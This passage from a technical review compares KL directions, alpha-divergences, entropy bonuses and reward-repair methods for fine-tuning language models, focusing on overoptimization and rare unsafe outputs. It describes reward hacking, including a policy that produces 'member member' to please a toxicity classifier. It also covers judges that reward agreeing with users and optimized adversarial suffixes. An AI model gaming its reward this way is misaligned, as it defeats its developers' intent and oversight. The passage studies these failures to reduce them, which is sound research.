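where ordinary DPO has β · log(u_preferred/u_rejected) inside the brackets. Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred response keeps its base probability, and training pushes the quantity in brackets to 3. Ordinary DPO then has to cut the rejected response to about 10^−13 of its base probability. The forward version needs to cut it only to 1/31. This is the inverse-proportional optimum again, now seen from the side of the loss.

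The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Penalty | Alignment accuracy | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 |

The forward penalty gave the most varied responses and the lowest accuracy. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 examples and a standard error of about 3 points, well below the 13-point gap between forward and reverse KL. The gap is harder to interpret because the same β regularizes with a different strength under each penalty, and a different β might have moved the forward version to another point on the same trade-off between variety and accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured neither the rate of unsafe responses nor reward hacking. They found that PPO became unstable when they subtracted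 a forward-KL penalty from the reward, because its values varied much more than those of a reverse-KL penalty, so they moved it into a separate loss.

Later work examined the choice of penalty in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where the complaint about reverse KL is that models lose skills and solution methods they used to have. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences during training and found that strengthening a reverse KL penalty quickly shrank the reverse KL to the base model, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A policy can thus have a low reverse KL to the base model and still have lost much of what the base model could do. This loss could help or hurt safety, because some of the lost behavior may be harmful.

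In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon one, but only on questions that the base model nearly always gets right. They identify these questions before training by sampling several base-model answers to each question. They then store a correct answer to each of these questions and train the policy to keep producing it. On all other questions they apply no penalty. In mathematics and database-query tasks, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO both on the first attempt and when several attempts were allowed. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty or with none could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

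Li and colleagues credit the mass-covering divergence with helping the model remember. However, their method also covers different questions from an ordinary penalty and uses only correct answers, and either change could have the same effect. Using only correct answers is more relevant to safety, because a forward penalty toward everything the base model says preserves its unsafe responses along with its skills, while one computed on selected answers preserves only what passes the selection.

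A forward KL penalty can also fail to prevent collapse. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) consider sets of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together in training, which they call "strategies". They prove that under a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, the optimum puts nearly all probability on one strategy once its reward lead is large enough relative to the penalty weight β.

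Under a forward penalty, if the best strategy leads every other by at least Δ, then λ − r is at least Δ for all the others, so together they hold at most β/Δ of the probability. Reaching 99% for the best strategy can therefore require Δ/β as high as 100. Under a reverse penalty, a best strategy that starts at 5% and leads all the others by Δ reaches 99% when Δ/β is about 7.5. The forward penalty thus resists complete concentration for longer. But when Δ/β is 2, it gives the best strategy at least half the probability, however rare that strategy was at the start, while the reverse penalty gives the strategy that started at 5% a probability of 28%.

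In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO runs eventually lost accuracy abruptly, with or without a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. The rewards were exact checks of answers, so the models had lost ability rather than learned to exploit a faulty scorer.

### Imitation as a guard against overoptimization

The forward penalty amounts to supervised training on the base model's responses, so a natural variation is to imitate other responses instead. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that adding such an imitation loss to DPO makes it pessimistic about responses that the preference data barely cover.

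The argument starts from a game. For each candidate policy, an adversary picks a reward model that fits the human comparisons reasonably well but rates the policy as low as possible relative to some baseline distribution of responses. The learner then chooses the policy that does best against its own adversary. A policy does poorly if it relies on responses whose quality the comparisons don't determine, because the adversary can rate those responses badly without fitting the comparisons any worse.

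The game looks impossible to play with a real language model, but it simplifies. Under suitable conditions the learner and the adversary can move in the opposite order without changing the solution. For a given reward model, the best policy under a reverse penalty is the reward-tilted distribution, which lets the researchers rewrite the reward in terms of the policy, as in DPO. What remains is

DPO loss + ηβ · E_baseline[−log π_θ(y)]

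where η sets how hard the adversary pushes the policy's rating down. The second term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning. Up to a constant, it is also a forward KL from the baseline to the policy.

The added term trains the policy to imitate preferred responses, which takes probability away from responses that nobody judged. This addresses the problem in Rafailov and colleagues' three-response example, where DPO's loss allowed a policy to favor an unjudged response.

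The theorem bounds the gap in true reward between the learned policy and any competing policy. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover the competing policy and the baseline, though not necessarily everything the model could say. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the reward models being considered, and the simplification needs a convexity-like property that neural networks don't generally have. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 445 at R = 3, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error shrinks than for predicting its size.

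The experiments trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, to imitate the preferred response in each pair. GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 56% of cases for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With 150 examples per comparison, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result on its own is clearly different from a tie. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92, respectively.

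Liu and colleagues also report that their method kept the preferred responses much more probable than DPO did, and take this as a sign of less overoptimization. But the added loss raises that probability directly, so it would have been higher even if the method did not improve true reward. A curve of judged quality against distance from the base model, like those of Rafailov and colleagues, would have been better evidence.

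The safety of imitation depends on the responses the policy imitates. With a fixed reward and a forward penalty toward a dataset, the optimum has the same form as before, with the dataset's distribution in place of π_ref. If 1% of the imitated responses are unsafe, the three-response example gives the same result as in the first table, with 0.51% unsafe at β ≈ 3.11. If none are unsafe, the optimum gives the unsafe response zero probability, which the reward-tilted target can never do.

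A preferred response can still be unsafe, since annotators only judged it better than the alternative. Suppose both responses to a harmful request comply, and annotators choose the less detailed one. DPO alone could still lower that response's absolute probability. The imitation loss keeps the probability up, which leaves less for a refusal that appears nowhere in the pair. The theorem doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee applies only to competing policies that the data cover, and the data don't cover a policy that refuses. But the theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, so developers could imitate only responses they have checked for safety.

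### Entropy bonuses flatten the base model

Another common remedy for collapse is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding a bonus η · H(π), where H is the entropy, to the usual reverse-penalized objective changes the optimum to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The bonus weakens the tilt, as a larger β would. It also raises the base probabilities to a power below one, which makes rare responses more likely relative to common ones.

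Keeping β + η = 1 isolates the flattening, because the reward then has the same influence as at β = 1 without a bonus. With η = 0.2, the overrated response's share rises from 2.0% to 7.5%, and the unsafe response's share rises from 0.05% to 0.12%. Both shares rise because the responses were rare, regardless of their scores.

This calculation treats "unsafe" as one response, but there are many unsafe responses. If the base model spreads the same 1% evenly over 1,000 of them, flattening lifts each one, and their combined share reaches 0.46%. Flattening favors any group of many individually improbable texts, and the largest such group is probably nonsense.

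At the extreme, *Beyond RLHF* drops the base model altogether and presents an entropy term as a correction to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. It argues that β should shrink toward zero as preference data accumulate, and that without an entropy term the optimum would then become a single response. The paper assumes that human preferences directly reveal the probabilities of an ideal language model. Under that assumption, the learned reward is a scaled log-probability that already reflects how plausible a text is, so the base model adds nothing.

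That works if the reward is accurate. With the example's faulty scores, and with β = 0 and η = 1, the overrated response gets 95% of the probability, compared with 2% under a KL penalty of the same strength. Its rarity in the base model no longer lowers its probability. The unsafe response gets 0.24%, about five times its share under the KL penalty. The practical version of the method also keeps a KL penalty, although the paper's convergence proofs set it to zero.

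## Why reward maximization also leaves rare unsafe responses

Like mass-covering fits, mode-seeking methods such as standard reinforcement learning can leave a tail of unsafe responses. With a KL penalty, the best policy is the reward-tilted distribution, which gives some probability to every response the base model could produce. Without a penalty, the best policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, but training approaches it more and more slowly.

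### How the training signal fades

In on-policy reinforcement learning, each update raises or lowers a sampled response's log-probability according to how far its score is above or below the average. A low-scoring unsafe response loses probability directly only when the policy produces it, so these direct updates become less frequent as the response gets rarer.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze the simplest case, in which every response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient. The push on a response's logit is then

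π_θ(y) · (r(y) − E_π[r])

The first factor is how often the policy produces the response. Suppose there is one safe response and one unsafe one, the safe one scores a point higher, and the learning rate is 0.4. Cutting the unsafe response from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,100 steps. Each further tenfold cut takes about ten times as many steps as the one before, as with the KL fits. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, and no faster. With an entropy bonus, the policy converges exponentially fast, but it converges to an optimum that gives every response some probability.

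In practice, training uses only sampled responses. If an unsafe response to a prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁵, it appears 0.2 times on average in 20,000 samples for that prompt, and there is an 82% chance that it never appears. As with the matching losses, training does not directly change the probability of a response that is missing from the samples.

Because a neural network shares weights across responses and prompts, training that discourages one insult probably discourages similar ones. If a type of bad response appears once in 100,000 samples on every prompt, a run of 400,000 samples will contain it about four times, and penalizing those samples can make it less likely on other prompts too. Shared weights don't help with unsafe responses that resemble nothing in the samples.

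### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tested whether deliberately producing bad outputs would keep their probability falling. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, called the proposal, to write responses that the current policy might give and that the reward model scores badly. The proposal's target is

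σ(y) ∝ π_θ(y) · exp(−κ · r(y))

where κ is a positive constant. This is the reward tilt with its sign reversed, applied to the current policy instead of the base model. RePULSe reweights the proposal's samples to bring them closer to σ and lowers the policy's log-probability of them, alongside the ordinary reinforcement-learning update.

Suppose the policy gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ to a bad response that scores 10 points below everything else. With κ = 1, the response's probability under σ is 18%. If the extra term has a weight of 0.1, it pushes the response's logit down by about 0.018 on average, compared with 0.0001 from reinforcement learning alone. This push also fades eventually, because σ contains the policy's probability, but much later.

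In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly of swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. PPO and RLOO reduced this total quickly at first and then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

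This experiment had no KL penalty, and by the end the policy was giving answers such as "member member", which the classifier scored highly. The policy had therefore hacked the reward while nearly eliminating swearing.

Two larger experiments used a KL penalty and 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial. In these experiments, a response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold.

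| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Every method used the same number of samples. RePULSe used half of its samples for the proposal, so its policy received half as many updates. It still gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus penalty) and the share of bad outputs. In the first setting, this advantage appeared where bad outputs were rarest.

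One baseline used the same suppression term but drew its samples from the policy instead of a trained proposal. RePULSe also achieved a better trade-off than this baseline, which suggests that the source of the samples matters as well as the extra penalty on bad outputs.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models by optimizing a ten-token suffix for each of ten harmful prompts. They drew 1,000 responses to each attacked prompt and counted the attack as a success if any response fell below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate. The test is sensitive to the tail, since a 0.1% chance of a bad response gives the attacker a 63% chance of success in 1,000 draws. However, ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate.

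With a KL penalty, the policy with the highest return keeps a few bad outputs, so removing them must lower the return. In principle the drop is small. Removing bad outputs that make up a share u of the reward-tilted distribution lowers the return by −β · log(1 − u), or roughly βu for small u. In the earlier example with an ordinary, an overrated and an unsafe response, removing the unsafe 0.05% at β = 1 would lower the return by only 0.0005 points. If the drop is larger in practice, it is probably because a network can't make bad outputs less likely without also changing the probabilities of other outputs.

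### A covering fit as the search tool

RePULSe fits its proposal by forward KL, the mass-covering direction. Critics blame mass-covering fits for preserving unsafe tails, but Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because they wanted the proposal to find as many kinds of bad output as possible. A mode-seeking proposal might produce only one kind of insult, leaving the policy's other faults uncorrected.

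The usual drawback of a covering fit also does less harm here. If the proposal produces some harmless responses, reweighting gives them little influence on the policy, but it can't restore a kind of bad output that the proposal never produces. The better KL direction therefore depends on what the model is for, and a developer could reasonably use forward KL to search for failures and reverse KL to train the model that people will use.

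Forward KL did not guarantee coverage even here, because the proposal learned from its own samples. When all the samples for a prompt were identical, updating with the simplest estimate of the forward-KL gradient made that response even more likely, and the proposal could collapse onto it. In the larger experiments, the researchers got better results from a contrastive estimate that has the same average gradient but makes no update when all the samples are identical.

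The experiments used small policies and short responses, so it is unclear whether RePULSe would work on a frontier model. A well-trained model produces so few bad outputs that the proposal model may get little signal to learn from. RePULSe also did worse than the baselines when weaker KL penalties slowed convergence and the baselines had twice as many policy updates. Because the proposal model is trained to be harmful, leaking it would be dangerous if it were capable.

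The larger experiments also couldn't reliably detect very rare failures. With 10,000 test responses per model, a failure rate of one in a million would almost always be measured as zero. Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model can also help measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 such samples.

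A more basic limit is that RePULSe relies on the reward model to define what counts as bad. Zhao and colleagues set strict thresholds to avoid counting answers that are merely irrelevant, and they accept that this misses some undesirable ones. If the reward model scores a harmful response too highly, σ gives that response less probability than the policy does, so RePULSe hardly suppresses it, while the ordinary reinforcement-learning term makes it more likely. Zhao and colleagues also used the same reward model for evaluation, so the reported rates of bad outputs would not reveal the problem.

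### Why mode-seeking training moves faster at first

Reward maximization has an advantage over imitation while bad responses are still common. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared methods by whether they train on fresh samples from the policy and whether they explicitly lower the probability of some responses. Methods with either feature generally beat supervised ones, which only imitate preferred or highly rewarded responses.

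The size of the advantage depended on how often the starting model gave the best responses. In one set of experiments, language models learned from preferences about length. When the shortest answers were best and the starting model rarely gave them, DPO did much better than imitating preferred answers. Fresh samples also helped PPO learn faster, and DPO on fresh samples did best. When answers of average length were best, all the methods did about equally well. With more realistic preference data, DPO again improved reward more than imitation did, both for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

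Tajwar and colleagues classify the faster methods as mode-seeking, including DPO, which Ji and colleagues link to forward KL. The two descriptions are compatible because Tajwar's group is describing how probability moves during training. They acknowledge that DPO doesn't minimize reverse KL, but argue that when it lowers a response's probability, the freed probability goes disproportionately to responses the policy already favors.

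They also prove that a single gradient step on reverse KL can separate good responses from bad ones more sharply than a step on forward KL. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 10% under the policy, while the target gives them 20% and 0.1%. With a learning rate of 1, one step widens the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.20 under forward KL and by 0.53 under reverse KL. But if both responses start at 0.1%, forward KL still widens the gap by 0.20, while reverse KL widens it by only 0.005. The theorem covers only the first case because it requires starting probabilities above a fixed floor. It explains why mode-seeking training quickly reduces common bad behavior, but it doesn't extend to the tail.

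DPO tended to lower the probability of even the preferred response in the Pythia model but not in the Mistral model. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the Mistral model had enough capacity, and the two responses in each of its training pairs differed enough, for DPO to separate them. They measured average reward throughout, so their experiments give no direct evidence about rare failures.

### Optimizing the worst outcomes

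If averaging hides rare failures, an obvious remedy is to optimize a different measure. The best-known alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied CVaR to GPT-2 and GPT-J, training them to continue film reviews positively and toxic comments politely. Training began with whole batches, so that the models could learn from good continuations, and gradually narrowed to the lowest-scoring part of each batch. The resulting models did better than ones trained on average reward, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts. However, each batch mixes many prompts, so its lowest-scoring part consists largely of responses to hard prompts and may contain few of the rare bad responses to easy ones.

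Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, defined the worst fraction separately for each prompt and trained one model that users can set to different levels of caution. They also retrained the earlier method at several levels, using a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and a learned harmlessness score. The choice of objective mattered at this scale, since on the worst 20% of outcomes a model trained on the worst 10% scored 8.48 and one trained on the worst 90% scored 5.57.

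But a response with a probability of 10⁻⁵ makes up only 0.01% of the worst tenth of outcomes. Focusing on a smaller fraction gives the response more weight but wastes more samples. Zhao and colleagues point out that training on the worst 1% by simple filtering discards 99% of the policy's outputs. Whatever the objective, it still takes 100,000 samples on average to sample that response once.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a constraint on the whole distribution of harm, because a limit on expected harm guarantees nothing about the tail. Ideally, for every level of harm, the trained policy would be no more likely than the base model to exceed it. This would stop training from making the tail worse, but a policy with the same tail as the base model would still satisfy the constraint.

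Maximizing average reward can make a tail worse, as Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *TAP* when they tested agents that use software tools. Every request was harmless, but in about one episode in ten, a hidden hazard meant that acting without checking first could cause damage. Checking always reduced the reward slightly. The table shows how often agents on two benchmarks caused harm when the hazard was present.

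| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

Acting directly earned a higher average reward even after counting the harm, so GRPO was learning what its objective rewarded. Too few samples therefore can't fully explain its failure here. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation when the penalties were four or eight times larger, partly because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. If one response in a group of eight causes harm, its standardized reward can't fall below −2.65, however large the penalty.

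TAP keeps the standardization but weights responses exponentially by how bad they are, so the single harmful response in such a group gets about 98% of the weight. Dong and colleagues show that without standardization this emphasis would fade during training, because the weights would then depend on the spread of rewards, which narrows as the policy's responses become more alike.

Even TAP needs harmful episodes to learn from. The researchers controlled the environment in CAPE-Bench, so they made the hazard appear in 40% of training episodes instead of 10% and reweighted the results to match its real frequency. When the danger is a rare response by the model itself, developers have no such setting and must first find the response with something like RePULSe's proposal.

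## Intermediate divergences, filtered targets and repaired rewards

A developer who wants less reward hacking without keeping an unsafe tail can change the divergence, the target or the reward. Each change has a different weakness, and some work better together.

### Between forward and reverse KL

The α-divergences form a continuous family with forward and reverse KL at its ends. For a policy π, a target p and a number α between 0 and 1,

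D_α = [1 − Σ_y π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0 this becomes forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL.

In the earlier example of overrated responses, the network could represent only three policies. For α up to about 0.64, the best fit for both targets is the broad policy, as under forward KL. Above about 0.69, the best fit is the good policy for target A and the overrated policy for target B, as under reverse KL. Between these values, the best fit is the broad policy for target A and the overrated policy for target B. An intermediate α can produce a compromise only if the network can represent one.

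For unsafe responses, the effect of α depends on the target. Suppose the policy gives unsafe responses 1% and otherwise has the target's proportions.

| α | Penalty if the target gives them one in a million | Penalty if the target gives them zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.079 | 1.0 |
| 1 (reverse KL) | 0.082 | Infinite |

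A reward-tilted target never gives a possible response zero probability, so here a larger α raises the penalty at most eightfold. If the target excludes unsafe responses, the penalty is roughly the excess probability divided by 1 − α, which grows without limit as α approaches 1. Changing the divergence therefore has a much larger effect on the tail if the target changes too.

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of divergences for language models, and is now mostly of historical interest. It introduced f-DPG, which can fit a policy to a target using any of a large class of divergences. The paper compared forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) on tasks such as producing positive sentiment and including a given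 word, but did not vary α. Most experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

Reverse KL generally gave high scores and low diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon balanced the two well. The order stayed the same up to 1.5 billion parameters. When the task was to include a rare word, the policies trained on forward KL ended up further from the target than the others, even as measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect noisy updates, since a sample that the policy greatly underweights gets a very large weight. In another test, where the policy had the same architecture as the target and could match it, reverse KL lost diversity early but then recovered it, while forward KL still lagged. Some of the differences between divergences therefore come from training rather than from their optima.

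These experiments tested neither overrated nor unsafe responses. In the sentiment task, for example, the same classifier supplied the reward and the final score.

### A target without wrong answers

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, combined α-divergences with a target that contains no wrong answers. Let v(y) be 1 if a checker accepts a response and 0 if it does not. The filtered target is

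p(y) = π_ref(y) · v(y) / Z

where Z is the share of the base model's responses that the checker accepts. Wrong answers get zero probability, and correct ones keep their relative probabilities from the base model. A covering fit to this target has no bad tail to copy.

With v as the reward, the reward-tilted distribution approaches this target as β goes to zero, because every correct answer has the same score.

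Their method, α-DPG, samples responses from the current policy and pushes each one's log-probability up or down according to

(p(y)/π_θ(y))^(1−α) − 1

minus the average of this quantity over the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer a tenth of its target probability. The first term is then 10 at α = 0, 3.2 at α = 0.5 and 1.002 at α = 0.999. Near α = 1, all correct answers count about equally, as in ordinary reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward. A wrong answer gets −1 at every α, so training pushes it down directly whenever a correct answer appears in the same group.

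The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify. They gave each trained model 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out problems.

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
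| α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |

Raising α made individual attempts more reliable but reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once. The second column is noisy because each problem is worth half a point. The drop of nine problems between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 is probably due more to chance than to α.

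GRPO with a strong KL penalty came within about a point of α = 0 on both measures. That penalty is a reverse KL, so raising β may also produce much of what looks like an effect of mass-covering. The α = 0 run also only approximates forward KL, because the researchers estimated Z from four responses per problem and capped large updates.

This experiment tested neither overrated responses, since Lean's checker is unlikely to accept a false proof, nor unsafe ones, since a failed proof harms nobody. But failed proofs show how much probability a policy can put on responses that its target excludes. At α = 0, 38% of attempts failed, compared with 28% at α = 0.999. Not all of these failures are due to the divergence, since the test problems were new to the models and some may have been too hard for them.

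### Why a limited policy still spills

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence from a filtered target splits into two parts. Let a be the share of the policy's responses that the checker accepts, and let π_A be the policy restricted to those responses. Then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − a^α) / [α(1 − α)] + a^α · D_α(π_A, p)

The first part penalizes spilled probability, and the second penalizes poor coverage of the accepted responses. As α approaches 1 the first part dominates.

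In their smallest example, the target gives 50% to each of two accepted responses and nothing to a rejected one. One policy gives each of the three responses about a third, and another gives the accepted responses 80% and 10% and the rejected one 10%. Forward KL is lower for the first policy (0.42 against 0.57), although that policy puts more than three times as much probability on the rejected response. At α = 0.5 the order reverses, with a divergence of 0.75 for the first policy and 0.58 for the second.

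The earlier network that could not separate frank answers from harmful ones shows what a developer gives up by raising α. A fifth of its non-cautious answers were unsafe, and frank, safe answers made up 5% of the target. If a filter removes unsafe answers from the target, the best fits are as follows.

| α | Frank, safe answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
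| 0.9 | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The ratio between the columns stays at four to one until both reach zero. Filtering the target has not trained the network to distinguish the two kinds of answer, so the network can reduce harm only by also being less frank.

Running the checker on every response before a user sees it would block the ones that fail. If 62% of attempts pass, sampling until one passes takes about 1.6 attempts on average. This requires a checker at deployment, which is easy to provide for proofs and harder for safety.

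### When a learned classifier is the filter

No program can verify that a response is safe the way Lean verifies a proof. A learned safety classifier could be used instead, but its mistakes would become part of the target.

Suppose the base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, and the classifier accepts 2% of the harmful answers and 95% of the refusals. The filtered target is still 16% harmful. On an ordinary prompt, where 1% of responses are unsafe, the same classifier would leave only 0.02%. The filter is therefore weakest on the prompts where it matters most. The classifier accepts every harmful response left in the target, so using it to monitor the trained model would not detect them.

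Filtering has an advantage over tilting by a faulty score, because it can't make any response more than 1/Z times as likely as under the base model. In the example with an ordinary, an overrated and an unsafe response, a filter that rejects only the unsafe one leaves the overrated one at 0.1%, while the tilt at β = 1 raises it to 2.0%. But Z is small on prompts where the base model usually misbehaves. It is 11% in the harmful-request example, so each wrongly accepted answer becomes almost nine times as likely.

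That limit applies to the target, and a policy trained at a high α may not stay within it. Near α = 1, training mostly maximizes the acceptance rate, which a policy can achieve by concentrating on one kind of harmful answer that the classifier misses. A low α discourages such concentration but increases spill. Kruszewski and colleagues ran no experiment with a learned classifier, but they acknowledge that in alignment "weaker adherence to constraints could be more concerning" than in theorem proving.

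### Repairing the reward before optimizing

If the scores are wrong, a developer can correct them before training the policy, but it is hard to choose which outputs experts should label. In the stylized model with rare, overrated outputs, almost all labels on base-model samples went to outputs that the judge already scored correctly.

Envelope sampling, the alternative that Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, looks for outputs that an optimized model might favor. It starts from the model that results from optimizing against the uncorrected judge. The researchers then assume that the true reward differs from the judge's score by no more than some limit, and ask how likely each output could become under any reward within that limit. If the optimized model gives an output probability p, the answer is

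p / [p + (1 − p) · exp(−σ/β)]

where σ is the largest amount by which the judge might underrate that output relative to the rest. Normalizing these values gives the envelope, the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labeling. With σ/β = 5, an output with probability 0.5 gets a value of 0.99 and one with probability 0.001 gets 0.13. The first was 500 times as likely as the second and is now about eight times as likely.

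A theorem explains the choice by bounding the loss from optimizing against the repaired reward. The bound is a constant times the product of the repaired reward's remaining error on the labeling distribution and the largest ratio between an output's probability under an optimized model and its probability under the labeling distribution. If labels are drawn from the base model and optimization raises the probability of a set of bad outputs from 1% to 50%, this ratio is at least 50. The envelope minimizes the worst-case ratio. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the judge's error, which the researchers say developers typically cannot verify.

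In the clinical-note experiment, repairing the judge with eight notes from the envelope instead of eight from the base model cut the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 19.8% to 1.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%. Quality was 0.658 with the envelope labels and 0.563 with the base-model labels, a difference of 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The untrained model scored 0.651, so the repair prevented the damage, but training against the repaired judge barely improved on no training. The language model that supplied the labels also rated quality.

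In the trivia experiment, where the judge rewarded agreement with the user, about half of the envelope's samples were wrong answers. After 256 labels on these samples, the error was 2.1%, compared with 3.1% for the original model and more than 33% when the labels were on base-model samples. Labeling all 116 question–answer pairs took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model. But each label corrected the score of only one question–answer pair, so the result doesn't show that the repair would carry over to new questions.

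Both experiments tested overrated responses. Neither tested unsafe responses as a separate category, although an invented blood pressure could certainly harm a patient.

The shape of the envelope may matter less than these results suggest. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labeling the optimized model's own outputs also suffices in both tasks. In the clinical experiment, they drew notes from that model and kept about 80% of them, so the two sources were similar. The envelope has an advantage when a judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts, or when it underrates good outputs that the optimized model has stopped producing. In simulations of the first case, keeping a single sample could require millions of draws. The researchers also describe how to train a model to produce envelope samples, but they have not yet shown that this works for language models at scale.

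A repaired reward would also help with the tail, because a developer could lower β safely. In the three-response example at β = 0.3, correcting the overrated response's score from +3 to −1 cuts its share of the target from 95.7% to 0.004% and leaves the unsafe response with 0.00005%. The average true reward is then about −0.00004, compared with −0.011 at the best β under the faulty score. This works only if the labels also reveal any unsafe response that the judge overrates.

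### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, leave the reward model as it is and vary how far to trust it. Their method needs no training. It draws N responses from the base model, scores them from 0 to 1, and picks one at random with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · r/β]^(1/(α−1))

Here α runs from 1 to 2. The formula comes from penalizing departure from the base model with the α-divergence family, extended past its reverse-KL end. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r/β), the usual exponential tilt. At α = 2, the penalty is the χ² divergence, which grows faster than KL as the policy moves away from the base model, and the weight is linear in the score. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential tilt, but only 1.8 times under the linear weight.

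To set α for a prompt, the method estimates how crowded the top of the score range is. Hsu and colleagues model the chance that a response scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). At κ = 0.1, a response has a one-in-ten-billion chance of scoring within 0.1 of the maximum, and at κ = 10 the chance is 79%. They call a large κ a heavy tail, which differs from the meaning in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where rare scores could be enormous. They estimate κ from the highest-scoring samples and set

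α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

with κ₀ usually the median of κ across prompts. Their approximate bounds on the loss favor the cautious linear rule when high scores are common and the exponential rule when they are rare.

The researchers tested this on two mathematics benchmarks and on multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry questions, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. They used correctness as the true reward. With up to 1,024 samples, accuracy under best-of-n and the exponential rule typically rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Under the linear rule, accuracy leveled off early. Best-of-Tails usually avoided the fall and reached a higher peak than the linear rule. It beat every alternative with Mistral-7B and one reward model on the harder mathematics benchmark, but only matched best-of-n or the linear rule in some other combinations.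 A test on open-ended instructions, with a larger reward model standing in for human judgment, showed a similar pattern.

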